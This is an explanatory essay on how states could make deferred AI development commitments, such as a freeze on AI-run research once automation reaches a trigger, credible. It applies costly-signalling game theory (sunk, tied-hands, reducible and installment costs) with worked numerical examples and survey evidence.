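# Tying hands and sinking costs: how to make deferred AI commitments credible

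## What a deferred AI commitment is and why it is hard to believe

A deferred AI commitment is a state's promise to limit its development of artificial intelligence when AI reaches a milestone, called the trigger, that the signatories agreed on in advance. The signatories carry on as before until the trigger is met, and then have to stop or slow something they would rather continue.

No two states have signed a binding commitment of this kind, though researchers have been drafting similar agreements for some years. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found that most attach duties to a threshold, usually the amount of computation used to build an AI system. A few add a ceiling above which nobody may build a system until adequate safety mechanisms exist.

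The automation of AI research has drawn more attention in 2026 than any other milestone. It is awkward for a treaty because a state that reaches it probably has more to gain from continuing than at any time before.

### The research, the chips and the weights

AI research automation means that AI systems do some or all of the work of developing new AI systems. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, divides that work into software engineering, which covers the code for experiments and new models, and "research taste", the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. IFP reports that the length of engineering task AI models can complete has been doubling about every seven months. The evidence on taste is less clear. In one open-ended project on an AI safety problem, models from the US company Anthropic improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers achieved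 23 percent in a similar five to seven days. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, uses a simple model to forecast that AI will handle over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have given earlier dates for full automation.

All of this runs on chips, processors built for very large volumes of arithmetic. Compute is the amount of that arithmetic, and engineers count it in floating-point operations, single calculations such as one multiplication. European Union law singles out models that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. A modern server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the leading developers fill data centres with them, so a rival state has some hope of finding and counting these servers.

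Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are in effect a large file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. IFP judges that well-resourced states can already steal the weights.

An automated research programme needs chips to run its AI researchers and their experiments, but the same chips could answer customers' questions instead. Because the chips can do either job, a government can order a halt to AI-run research without scrapping any of them, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the research has stopped.

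### Three moments in the life of the promise

Take two states, A and B, each home to some of the world's leading AI developers. A is eight months ahead, which is roughly the lead that IFP gives the United States over China. They agree that once AI systems carry out 80 percent of the research tasks at any leading developer in either country, both governments will stop the scaling of AI-run research: no developer may give it more compute than it had on that day. (The 80 percent is only for illustration.)

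At signing, AI does perhaps half of the work. Neither government has to close anything, and no company loses a contract. Some time later, maybe six months or two years, AI's measured share of the work reaches 80 percent and the trigger fires. Each government must then choose whether to enforce the freeze or let the research grow, openly or in secret.

The middle moment may be open to dispute, because "share of research" can be measured in several ways. IFP lists some measures that developers could report, including how much compute goes to AI-designed versus human-designed experiments and how often a human reviews each type of task. Two such measures could cross 80 percent many months apart. The companies hold nearly all the figures, and US law requires them to publish very few.

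People tracking AI progress can disagree even about what has already happened. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests suggest AI capabilities are improving faster with its recent Mythos models, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A treaty's wording could make such disagreements worse. Suppose A and B had agreed that the trigger fires once 80 percent automation is either measured or confidently expected. A could then announce, based on its forecasts, that the trigger had fired, while B denied it based on the same evidence.

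### Why states might defer at all

The simplest reason to defer a limit on AI is that imposing it now would mean giving up benefits now. IFP warns against slowing frontier AI development lightly, because advanced AI may bring faster growth and new cures, and nobody knows yet how much danger automated research will add. A deferred limit doesn't restrict those benefits until the danger is real, or at least until the agreed sign of it appears.

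Deferral also lets people who disagree about the facts sign the same commitment. IFP observes that people disagree about slowing AI research partly because they make different predictions about how much automation and speed-up are possible. A minister who thinks 80 percent automation is a fantasy can promise to stop there and believe he is giving up nothing, while a colleague who expects it next year gets the protection she wants.

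If capabilities start to jump every few weeks, governments will not have time to negotiate what a freeze covers, so IFP wants the rules for such a period drafted in advance.

The promise is easy to sign because it requires little of the signer at the time, but for the same reason the signature is a poor guide to what he will do later. The sceptical minister has agreed to stop only in a case he does not expect to meet, and if it does arise, he will be considering the question for the first time.

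### How credibility drains away as the trigger nears

Rough arithmetic shows how the temptation changes as AI does more of the research. Suppose AI does a share *s* of research tasks in almost no time, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research that took a year now takes 1 − *s* of a year, so progress runs at 1/(1 − *s*) times the old pace. If A stops completely while B carries on, B closes its eight-month gap, measured at the old pace, in 8 × (1 − *s*) months.

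| Share of research tasks done by AI | Pace of progress, all-human research = 1 | Months for B to catch up if A stops |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.8 |

If B cheated at signing, when the share is a half, it would need four months to catch up with A, and A might well notice and resume work. At the trigger, B would need about seven weeks. A, the leader, is also more tempted to cheat by then. If A continues for a year at five times the old pace while B stands still, its lead grows from eight months to more than five years. A cheating state's breakout time, the time it would need to reach the forbidden capability, will matter a good deal for every device meant to restrain it.

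These figures are almost certainly too simple. IFP acknowledges that full automation might only keep progress on its present trend, because research could run short of compute or each discovery could take more effort than the last. The reward for cheating would then rise much less, but so would the danger that A and B wrote the treaty to avoid, since both come from the same acceleration. The drafters therefore cannot count on the temptation to cheat being small if the danger is large.

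A deferred commitment is also hard to believe because the government that has to carry it out may not be the one that signed it. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order which, as Scholefield and colleagues note, imposed reporting duties on anyone training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on his first day back in office. A domestic order is far easier to undo than a treaty, but this one required only reporting, which is a much lighter burden than a halt.

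Even without a change of leader, a promise that was rational to make may not be rational to keep. A signs to get B's promise in return, but by the time the trigger fires, A already has that promise. If B complies, A gains by continuing alone, and if B cheats, A loses badly by being the only one to stop. Continuing therefore looks better in both cases unless A's own breach would bring some loss on A, and B's officials can reason the same way about themselves.

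If each side expects the other to break its promise later, each will start preparing for that on the day of signing, with more chips and more secrecy, and the treaty will have changed very little even before anyone breaches it.

### Not knowing and not resisting

Two separate problems are at work here.

The information problem is that A does not know what B intends. A government that plans to cheat has good reason to sign, since signing requires nothing of it now and may lead A to restrain itself later. It will sign the same text and make the same speeches as a government that intends to comply.

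Relations between the United States and China show how little a state's ordinary conduct reveals about whether it is sincere. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that three US agencies accused six Chinese firms in September of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their outputs, probably with their government's awareness. China called the charge groundless. Beijing says that it takes AI safety seriously, and it objects to measures that could stop it catching up. Both a state that sincerely wanted safety and one that was stalling would say this. American intentions are no easier for China to judge. In the same document, IFP recommends both preparing for cooperation with China and tightening chip controls to lengthen the American lead.

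The incentive problem remains even when intentions are good and everyone knows it. B's ministers may sign sincerely, and A may have excellent intelligence confirming this. If the same ministers learn two years later that seven weeks of quiet work would put them level with A, and that A's ministers face a similar calculation, they may break a commitment they meant to keep when they signed it.

When a promise is broken, an outsider can seldom tell whether the signatory acted in bad faith from the start or meant to keep it and later found the temptation to break it too strong. In the mid-2010s, for example, the United States and China agreed to stop hacking each other. In *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis doubts that the deal ever had teeth and says that any it had are "pretty much gone now".

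The difference matters when drafting an agreement. Perfect knowledge of B's intentions would let A avoid a dishonest partner, but it would not stop an honest partner's resolve from weakening later. A large and certain loss for breaking the agreement would restrain both kinds of partner, so A would have less need to know which kind B was. The political scientist James Fearon draws a relevant distinction between costs that a state incurs at the start and costs that it incurs only if it backs down.

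### Where things stood in early December 2026

On July 28, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. IFP later put the number of signatories at over 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their reason, which is that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". He points out that they asked for a way to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

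IFP has since given "pacing" an if-then form. Analysts would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If research crossed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move compute and staff towards safety work or towards spreading existing AI more widely. This is not quite a deferred commitment, because IFP does not recommend committing to any particular set of guidelines, and a crossed threshold would only lead officials to consider action. IFP also wants public money for technology to check compliance, and regards none of that technology as mature.

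Governments have agreed on less. After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to the White House text quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an incident channel requires the two sides only to admit that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first, which is presumably why they could agree on one. A freeze on research would require much more. The two governments were still developing the channel on November 12, according to EconoTimes's *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*.

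Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told reporters that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's official account had one line on AI (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI. Three days before the meeting, the US had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad (Reuters in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

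Neither government has published terms for the guardrails or accepted any trigger. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters lists import duties and the tariff truce as the unfinished business for that meeting.

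## Costs paid now and costs paid on breach

A government that wants others to believe its promise can give up something valuable when it makes the promise, or arrange to lose something later if it breaks it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) called the first "sinking costs" and the second "tying hands". He compared them in a game about threats of war, where the mechanics are easier to see than in a promise of restraint.

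### Fearon's game

A defender and a challenger both want a piece of territory. The defender knows how much the territory is worth to it, and the challenger has to guess. The defender moves first and chooses what signal to send, if any. The challenger sees this choice and decides whether to challenge. If it does, the defender has the last move and either fights or concedes.

Suppose the defender would win a war half the time and fighting would cost it 20. A resolved defender values the territory at 60, so war is worth 30 − 20 = 10 to it, and it will fight if challenged. An unresolved defender values the territory at 30, so war is worth 15 − 20 = −5 to it, and it would rather concede and get nothing. Both will announce that they intend to fight.

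Now suppose the defender can spend 40 on something with no military use before the challenger decides. If this keeps the challenger away, a resolved defender keeps territory worth 60 and nets 20, which is better than the 10 it would get from war. An unresolved defender values the territory at only 30, so it doesn't spend the 40. The challenger can then tell the two apart by who spent the money, which game theorists call a separating outcome. In a pooling outcome, both kinds of defender act alike and the challenger learns nothing.

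To tie hands, the leader instead vows in public to fight, and voters will impose a cost of 40 if the leader retreats. Political scientists call this an audience cost. The leader pays it only after being challenged and retreating.

The table gives the unresolved defender's payoffs once a challenge has come.

| Signal sent earlier | If it concedes | If it fights | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −5 | Concedes |
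| Sunk cost of 40 | −40 | −45 | Concedes |
| Tied hands, 40 for backing down | −40 | −5 | Fights |

The sunk cost lowers the defender's payoffs from fighting and conceding by 40 each, so it doesn't change the choice. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, calls the function of such a cost "purely informational", because the state has already spent the money when it makes its last decision. The tied-hands cost takes 40 off only the payoff from conceding, so a defender that would have conceded now fights.

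One of Fearon's two main results from the game is that leaders never bluff with either signal: no leader sinks costs or ties their hands and then backs down when challenged. Bluffing with a weaker signal doesn't work either. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) explains that a leader who means to fight loses nothing by tying their hands, so such a leader ties them as tightly as possible, and anything less looks like weakness. Fearon admits that real leaders sometimes bluff, and treats this as a puzzle for the model.

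The other result is that leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands makes war more likely. Honest leaders save the money they would otherwise have spent up front. The last row of the table shows the extra risk. A challenger that presses on gets a war with a defender that would have conceded if its hands had been free.

### Turning the threat into a promise of restraint

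In Fearon's model, leaders incur a penalty if they threaten to act and then hold back. A state that breaks a deferred AI commitment instead acts after promising to hold back. When the trigger fires, states A and B are tempted to keep expanding AI-run research, so any penalty has to apply to that expansion.

If state A pays a sunk cost when it signs an agreement with state B to freeze its research, it loses the same amount whether it later freezes the research or carries on. B may learn something about A's intentions from the payment, but the payment gives A no reason to stop. A tied-hands cost does, because A suffers it only if it carries on. Sunk costs can therefore help with the information problem, while tied-hands costs help with the incentive problem and may also help with the information problem, since a state that plans to cheat has more reason to refuse them.

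Tying hands also carries a different danger for a freeze than for a threat. A leader bound to a threat may end up in an unwanted war, but one bound to a freeze may have to keep it while the other side cheats. Each side will therefore presumably want its penalty to lapse if the other breaks the agreement first.

Yoder argues that states generally find it harder to signal restraint than resolve, and several of his reasons apply well to AI commitments. A rising state that is still weak has to cooperate whatever it wants, so observers can learn little from its good conduct about what it will do once it is strong. The signals of restraint that scholars usually recommend, such as cutting forces or forgoing offensive weapons, also make an honest state more vulnerable to third parties. Some honest states therefore won't send them, so a dishonest state that sends only a weak signal no longer stands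 out. Observers may also be unsure what an action reveals about a state's aims. Yoder gives the example of China's conduct in the South China Sea, which could reflect local claims or much wider ambitions. A new data centre would be at least as hard to interpret.

Fearon had short crises in mind when he favoured tying hands. Over longer periods leaders and circumstances change, and Fearon thought sunk costs might then be "the only feasible options" (quoted in Yoder). A deferred AI commitment may have to last that long, so his preference for tying hands doesn't necessarily apply. It probably applies better where the penalty doesn't depend on who is in office.

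### Signalling and commitment

A signal changes what others believe about a state, and a commitment changes the state's later incentives. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, built a model in which both can happen. A state decides whether to join an institution, and a partner then decides whether to cooperate with that state. If the partner cooperates, the new member either cooperates in return or reneges. The institution can impose an entry cost, a penalty for reneging, or both.

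In another made-up example, reneging is worth 10 before any penalty, and cooperation is worth 6 to a reliable state and 2 to an unreliable one. Without a penalty, both would renege. A penalty of 6 cuts the value of reneging to 4, so the reliable state cooperates but the unreliable one still reneges. Martin calls this a weak commitment. With free entry, both kinds join, and the partner has to decide whether to cooperate without knowing which kind it faces. If the partner gains 4 from mutual cooperation and loses 12 when cheated, it should cooperate only if it thinks the chance of facing a reliable state is above 12/(4 + 12), or 75 percent.

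An entry cost of 5 would separate the reliable state from the unreliable one. The reliable state would join because it would pay 5 for a benefit of 6. The unreliable state would stay out because it could get only 4 by cheating. At a cost of 3, both would join, and at 7, neither would. To separate them, the entry cost has to lie between what cheating yields after the penalty and what a reliable state gains from cooperating.

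Martin's payoffs stay fixed after entry, but deferred AI commitments are a problem because their payoffs change. Suppose the trigger raises the reward for reneging from 10 to 15. Cheating is then worth 9 after the penalty, which is more than the reliable state gets from cooperating, so even the reliable state cheats. The 5 it paid at signing does not affect that decision. An unreliable state that foresaw the change would have paid the 5, expecting to come out 4 ahead. Drafters who set the entry cost based on today's temptation will therefore fail to screen out the state they most want to exclude. The penalty would have to exceed 13 to keep both states cooperating after the trigger.

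Real institutions seem to differ in which of the two jobs they do. Martin cites Jana von Stein's study of an article of the International Monetary Fund's treaty under which states promise to avoid certain currency restrictions. Von Stein found that states which would struggle to comply tended not to sign, and that signing added almost no further restraint. By contrast, Yoram Haftel found that foreign investment responded to investment treaties that both sides had ratified but not to mere signatures, which suggests that investors cared about the binding part.

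A single act can also sink costs and tie hands at once. Slantchev's example is military mobilisation, which costs money whatever happens and improves the chance of winning. Suppose the unresolved defender in the earlier example spends 10 on troops, which raises its chance of victory from a half to three quarters. War is now worth 22.5 − 20 = 2.5 to it, not counting the 10 already spent, so it will fight. Slantchev found that, contrary to Fearon's result, bluffing becomes possible in a game of this kind, and that the two sides can arm until each prefers war to giving way.

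Similarly, a state that showed restraint by dismantling some of its computing capacity when it signed would bear a loss at once and have less to gain from a later breach, because it would have fewer chips to run the research on. A state that bought more chips between signing and the trigger would raise its reward for breach, even if its speeches were friendly.

### Two more kinds of cost

Sunk and tied-hands costs differ in when the state incurs them and in whether their size depends on what it does later. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) pointed out that these two features can combine in four ways, and that scholars had mostly worked with only two. He named the other two installment costs and reducible costs.

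| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does keeping or breaking the promise change it? | Example in a deferred AI commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the start | No | A pays for a joint testing laboratory and can never recover the money |
| Reducible | At the start | Yes, keeping the promise recovers it | A leaves a deposit abroad and gets it back after enforcing the freeze |
| Installment | Over time | No | A pays inspectors every year |
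| Tied-hands | Later | Yes, only breach brings it on | A loses access to imported chips if inspectors find a breach |

Many signals that people loosely call sunk include installment costs. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in Europe. He puts the special infrastructure for holding the weapons at $384 million in total, and estimates that maintaining one such base takes about $260 million every year. Some installments are unavoidable, because stopping would cost more than going on. Others last only as long as the state chooses to pay, so its promise to keep paying must also be credible. Quek notes that installments of this second kind may need a tied-hands cost to support them. Inspections of AI data centres would usually be of the second kind, since a government can send inspectors home.

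A reducible cost can be a literal deposit, but in Quek's account it can also be money a state spends now to make its threat less painful to carry out. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy started a civil defence programme and planned fallout shelters. The shelters would have done little to help the US fight, but they would have made war less terrible for Americans and so made the threat of war easier to believe. A government that expected to freeze AI research could likewise build its inspection agency early and help its companies find other uses for their compute, so that the freeze would hurt less when it came. Yoder reports that Dan Altman and Quek found that reducible costs are far more common in international relations than pure sunk costs, though the examples tend to be military preparations that back up a threat.

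### Quek's experiments

In December 2017, Quek ran four survey experiments with 1,707 American adults recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Everyone read about Country X, which threatens war unless Country Z withdraws from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each person one kind of cost and a cost level of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

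| Kind of cost | Average score at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 | Rise from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | 0.85 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | 0.46 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | 0.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | 1.84 |

Of the four kinds of cost, only the reducible cost helped at both levels. For the other three, a small cost was no more convincing than no cost. The installment cost did worst, perhaps because people discount future payments, and its rise from 0 to 10 was small enough to be chance (p = 0.147).

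Comparing scores within a column doesn't establish that tied hands are more credible than sunk costs. At a cost of zero, the four signals are identical in substance, yet their scores range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording of the descriptions must account for much of the difference. It is safer to compare how much the scores rise within each row, and the rise for the reducible cost is clearly the largest.

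Even so, the participants were members of the public judging a threat between invented countries. Quek mentions a study in which very senior decision-makers reacted to costly signals much as the public did, which is somewhat reassuring. His own earlier experiment is less so. Senders were more likely to sink costs when their resolve was high, as the theory predicts, but receivers backed down just as often without the signal as with it, so a state could sink large costs to prove its sincerity without changing anyone's mind.

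### The four costs applied to AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the four mechanisms to AI policy. It lists public commitments, such as policy statements and votes in international bodies, as examples of tying hands. It classes licensing rules and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, continued verification of AI systems and accounting for the chips in data centres as installment costs, and investment in models whose workings people can interpret as a reducible cost.

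They examine three cases: military AI, AI that respects democratic rights, and companies' releases of large language models. In the third, they discuss Anthropic's decision to hold back its model Claude until another company had released something similar, and they class the delay as an installment cost. They also warn that some signals are costly by accident. For example, when the US government promotes "democratic AI", it may alienate partners who don't share those values, and it exposes itself to charges of hypocrisy.

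The report's definition of a costly signal is narrower than its list of examples. It defines one as a signal for which the sender incurs a cost if it backs down, which strictly fits only tied-hands costs and loosely fits reducible ones. A licensing rule, for example, costs the same whether or not the government later keeps some other promise. The examples are useful as a set of options, but a drafter would have to ask which promise each one supports and what happens to the cost if the state breaks that promise.

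Daniels returned to the subject in December 2023 with an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) summarises it as a discussion of President Biden's executive order on AI and the need for clear signals. President Trump later revoked the order, which makes it a fairly good example of a weak tie. Other researchers have since used the four kinds of cost to analyse mutual restraint between states developing advanced AI, and have added foreclosure guarantees, which remove the option of breaking a promise. Thomas Schelling, the economist who made tying hands famous, used one name for both penalties and foreclosure. The distinction matters because a government may decide to break its promise and accept the penalty, whereas foreclosure leaves it no way to break the promise.

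### Do audiences punish broken promises?

A public pledge ties a leader's hands with the least sacrifice up front, but it works only if somebody punishes the leader for breaking it. Experiments on threats mostly find that voters punish leaders who back down. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, run during the 2016 presidential transition, found that Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for making a threat and backing down, which is evidence against the idea that party loyalty has eliminated audience costs. Quek also cites several studies suggesting that authoritarian leaders face audience costs.

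Historical evidence for the theory is weaker. Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers and, as Quek reports, found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them. The experiments may also partly measure something else, since Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, found that people penalise leaders for threatening force in the first place, as well as for being inconsistent afterwards.

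Very few experiments test promises to hold back, the kind of commitment that matters here. In *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Levy, McKoy and colleagues asked Americans about a president who threatens to intervene in a conflict and then stays out, and about one who promises to stay out and then goes in. Respondents punished both, but they punished the president who backed out of a threat more. Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment in July and August 2021. In *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), they again found a penalty for backing out, but a president who broke a promise to stay out lost no support compared with a consistent one.

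That replication weakens the case for relying on voters to enforce an AI freeze. Yoder thinks the problem goes beyond one experiment, because publics tend to value a reputation for strength and a hawkish public has little reason to punish a leader for dropping a concession to a rival. He adds that the experiments concern sudden crises, whereas long-term reassurance is probably harder.

Trade agreements are a closer comparison in one respect, because they also involve a promise to refrain from something profitable. In a survey experiment by Chaudoin (2012), people who already had a view on trade policy reacted only mildly to news that their leader had broken an agreement. The breach mattered mainly to people with no opinion. If AI works the same way, a public pledge will bind a leader least once the trigger has fired and most voters have decided whether they want to race ahead. Voters who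 fear automated research might still punish a leader for restarting it, but they would be reacting to the policy rather than the breach, and might have done the same without a treaty.

Foreign audiences could help punish a breach. Allies may distrust a government that drops its commitments, but Yoder notes that this matters only if they can credibly threaten to leave and dislike what the government did. An ally that faces the same rival may welcome the end of the freeze.

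### Why states keep their hands free

States may not want to tie their hands even when the commitment would hold. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, the opening chapter of *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) argues that governments almost always avoid tying their hands over war because they fear being dragged into "the wrong war". They would rather sink costs, which adds credibility while leaving them free to stay out.

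Reiter's evidence comes mainly from after 1945. He finds that every alliance treaty since then is worded loosely enough for a member to stay out of a war without violating the treaty. Small troop deployments that look like tripwires had other purposes, and no state has made a threat automatic by giving a computer the power to start a war. In Reiter's account, leaders who tie their hands do so no more tightly than they think necessary.

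Reiter counts no clear violations after 1945 once the flexible wording is taken seriously, while Martin cites a figure from Brett Ashley Leeds that allies break their commitments about 25 percent of the time in war. The difference may simply reflect different periods and definitions, but a treaty with enough escape clauses will produce very few violations and may not restrain anyone much.

It is unclear how far this applies to AI. Reiter limits his claim to commitments to go to war, and says that in other fields states will weigh credibility against flexibility and may choose differently. A state can keep a research freeze without risking nuclear destruction. But a government that believes its rival is weeks from overtaking it may see the wrong freeze as nearly as dangerous as the wrong war, and will look for similarly loose wording.

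The disagreement between Fearon and Reiter may depend partly on what leaders know when they make the promise. Fearon's defender already knows what the territory is worth to it, so it cannot discover later that tying its hands was a mistake. A and B will learn a great deal about the technology and each other between signing and the trigger. That makes flexibility more valuable to them than it is in Fearon's game, and also makes each want the other to have less of it.

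A public pledge therefore seems a poor way to bind governments to an AI freeze. A material loss that someone else has the means and motive to impose looks more promising, but the more effective it is, the more governments will resist it.

### How to classify a proposed device

Anyone with a draft clause in hand can sort it as follows.

1. List each cost in the device separately, because most devices contain several.
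2. Note when the state pays each one: at signing or afterwards.
3. Compare what the state will have paid in the end if it keeps the promise with what it will have paid if it breaks it. If the totals are equal, the cost is sunk when the state pays at signing and an installment when it pays afterwards. If breach makes the total larger, the cost is reducible when the state pays at signing and tied-hands when it pays afterwards.
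4. Where the cost depends on breach, name whoever must impose the penalty or withhold the refund, and ask whether they would still want to after the trigger. For an installment cost, ask whether the state can just stop paying.
5. Look for anything the state has bought that pays off only if it breaks the promise, and count it against the device.
6. Ask whether breach is still possible at all. If the device has removed the option, it is a foreclosure guarantee and the four labels don't apply.

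Suppose B agrees to place $20 billion in a foreign account until it has kept the freeze for two years, and to pay $200 million a year for inspectors. A will cut off B's chip imports if the inspectors find a breach. The $20 billion is a reducible cost, provided the bank's home government would actually keep it from B. The inspectors' fees are an installment cost that B can end by expelling them. The import ban is a tied-hands cost, and its strength depends on whether A would still impose it while its own chip companies were asking for permission to sell.

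## Working out how large the penalty must be

Whether a $20 billion deposit would hold B to a freeze depends on what B stands to gain by breaking it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) used a small game adapted from Fearon's to work out how large the penalty must be relative to the gain. They asked how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, since a rival that feared this might attack first. This promise is not a treaty, but it resembles a deferred commitment in the most important respect, because a state makes it now and has to keep it after its power has grown.

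### The game

State A, whose rival is State B, is on its way to a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that A could prevail over any other state and stay ahead indefinitely. A is either sincere or insincere (Patell and Guest say "restrained" or "aggressive"). An insincere A would benefit from using the advantage against B, while a sincere A would not. A knows which type it is, but B knows only how likely each type is.

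1. A chooses a signal of size m, which can be zero.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to attack before A's advantage arrives. If B attacks, each side loses c and the game ends.
3. If B has held back, A obtains the advantage and decides whether to use it. If A leaves B alone, both score zero, apart from anything A has paid for its signal. If A uses the advantage, B loses V<sub>B</sub>, which is more than c, and an insincere A gains the prize, V.

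| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| V | What an insincere A gains by using its advantage (V<sub>D</sub> in the original) | 100 |
| c | What an early war costs each side | 30 |
| V<sub>B</sub> | What B loses if A uses its advantage | 90 |
| m | The size of A's signal: a penalty, a payment or a deposit | Varies |
| π | The chance, as B sees it at the start, that A is sincere | Varies |
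| r | What an insincere A loses by leaving its advantage unused | 0 at first |
| p | The chance that a sincere A turns insincere before the last step | 0 at first |

The values are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. For a research freeze, "using the advantage" means breaking the freeze once the trigger has fired.

Without any signal, B has to rely on its estimate of the probability, 1 − π, that A is insincere. B loses 30 if it attacks. It loses 90 if it holds back and A turns out to be insincere, so it attacks if it puts that probability above one third.

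### A penalty that binds both kinds of state

Suppose the signal ties A's hands, so that A loses m only if it uses its advantage. An insincere A then gets V − m from breaking its promise and zero from keeping it. It keeps the promise if m is at least V, which here means a penalty of 100. (At exactly 100 it is indifferent, and Patell and Guest assume that it complies.)

B has no reason to attack a state under such a penalty. Patell and Guest also assume that B would take a refusal of the penalty as proof of bad intentions and attack, which would lower A's payoff by 30. Both kinds of A therefore accept the penalty, and neither breaks the promise. In this pooling outcome, B learns nothing about A's intentions, but it no longer needs to, because the penalty would restrain an insincere A as well.

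A penalty of 90 would achieve nothing in this example, because an insincere A would accept it, wait, and break the promise for a net gain of 10.

Raising the penalty won't make an insincere A refuse, either. It can always accept and then comply, which leaves it at zero, and refusing would leave it at −30. To get a separating outcome, Patell and Guest have to give the insincere state an extra reason to dislike compliance. They suppose that it worries more than a sincere state would about B catching up later, so that leaving its advantage unused costs it r. It will refuse the penalty only if two conditions hold:

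- V ≤ m − c. Accepting and then cheating, which yields V − m, must be no better than an early war, which yields −c. In the example, the penalty must be at least 130.
- c ≤ r. Accepting and then complying, which yields −r, must be no better than an early war either. In the example, r must be at least 30.

With a penalty of 135 and r at 40, an insincere A would lose 35 by cheating, 40 by complying and 30 by refusing, so it would refuse. B would then know that A is insincere, and the two would go to war. A drafter might reasonably prefer the pooling outcome, which needs a smaller penalty and avoids war.

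Patell and Guest don't point out that the same payoffs can require a larger penalty. If an insincere state would lose 20 by complying, a penalty of 100 no longer restrains it, because it would break even by cheating. The penalty has to cover V + r, or 120, so a government that fears being overtaken needs a larger penalty than one that only wants the gain from cheating.

A reducible cost, such as a deposit, binds both kinds of state if it is at least V, the same threshold as for a penalty. Patell and Guest think such a cost is more promising than a public pledge, whose audience costs they expect to be far below V.

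### Why payments that A never recovers fail

Now suppose A makes a payment m at the start that it can't recover. A sincere A would pay up to 30, which is what it saves by avoiding a war. An insincere A would pay up to 130, because it avoids the same war and then wins the prize of 100. Any payment large enough to deter an insincere A is therefore far more than a sincere A would accept, so no value of m produces a separating outcome, even with the loss r added.

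Installment costs fail for the same reason. A incurs them whatever it does, so an insincere A just deducts them from the value of the prize.

In Fearon's game, sunk costs worked because the resolved defender valued the territory more and could outspend the bluffer. Here, the state B wants to screen out is the one willing to spend more.

### When an early payment does separate

That result depends on who gains more from being believed, and it can reverse. Suppose a sincere state values a deal at 40 and an insincere one values it at 15. As with Martin's entry cost, any signing cost between 15 and 40 separates them. At 20, the sincere state signs and the insincere one doesn't. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) gives a general condition of this sort: costly signals can reassure if trustworthy states will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

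The insincere state might value the deal at only 15 if signing meant giving up something it wanted immediately and gave it little chance to cheat later. But if signing gains it two quiet years to build data centres, and it values that time at 100, it will accept a penalty of 20, and would also accept the 40 at which the sincere state drops out. Yoder describes American observers facing this difficulty with China in the early 2000s. China was cooperating with US-led institutions, but a hostile China would probably have done the same, because cooperation let it keep growing without provoking opposition.

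In a later version of Kydd's model, two players meet twice, and each may be benign or hostile. A hostile player who cooperates in the first round gives up an immediate gain, hoping to exploit a trusting partner in the second. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested this with 321 people, mostly undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. If the chance of a benign partner is one in three, the experiment's payoffs imply that a hostile player will reveal itself only if the first round is worth at least two thirds as much as the second. If the first round is worth more than twice as much as the second, even benign players won't risk cooperating.

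In the experiment, when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves, so cooperation was weak evidence of good intentions. Their share rose to nearly 85 percent when the first round was worth twice the second. A deferred AI commitment looks much more like the first case, since it requires little at signing and a great deal at the trigger.

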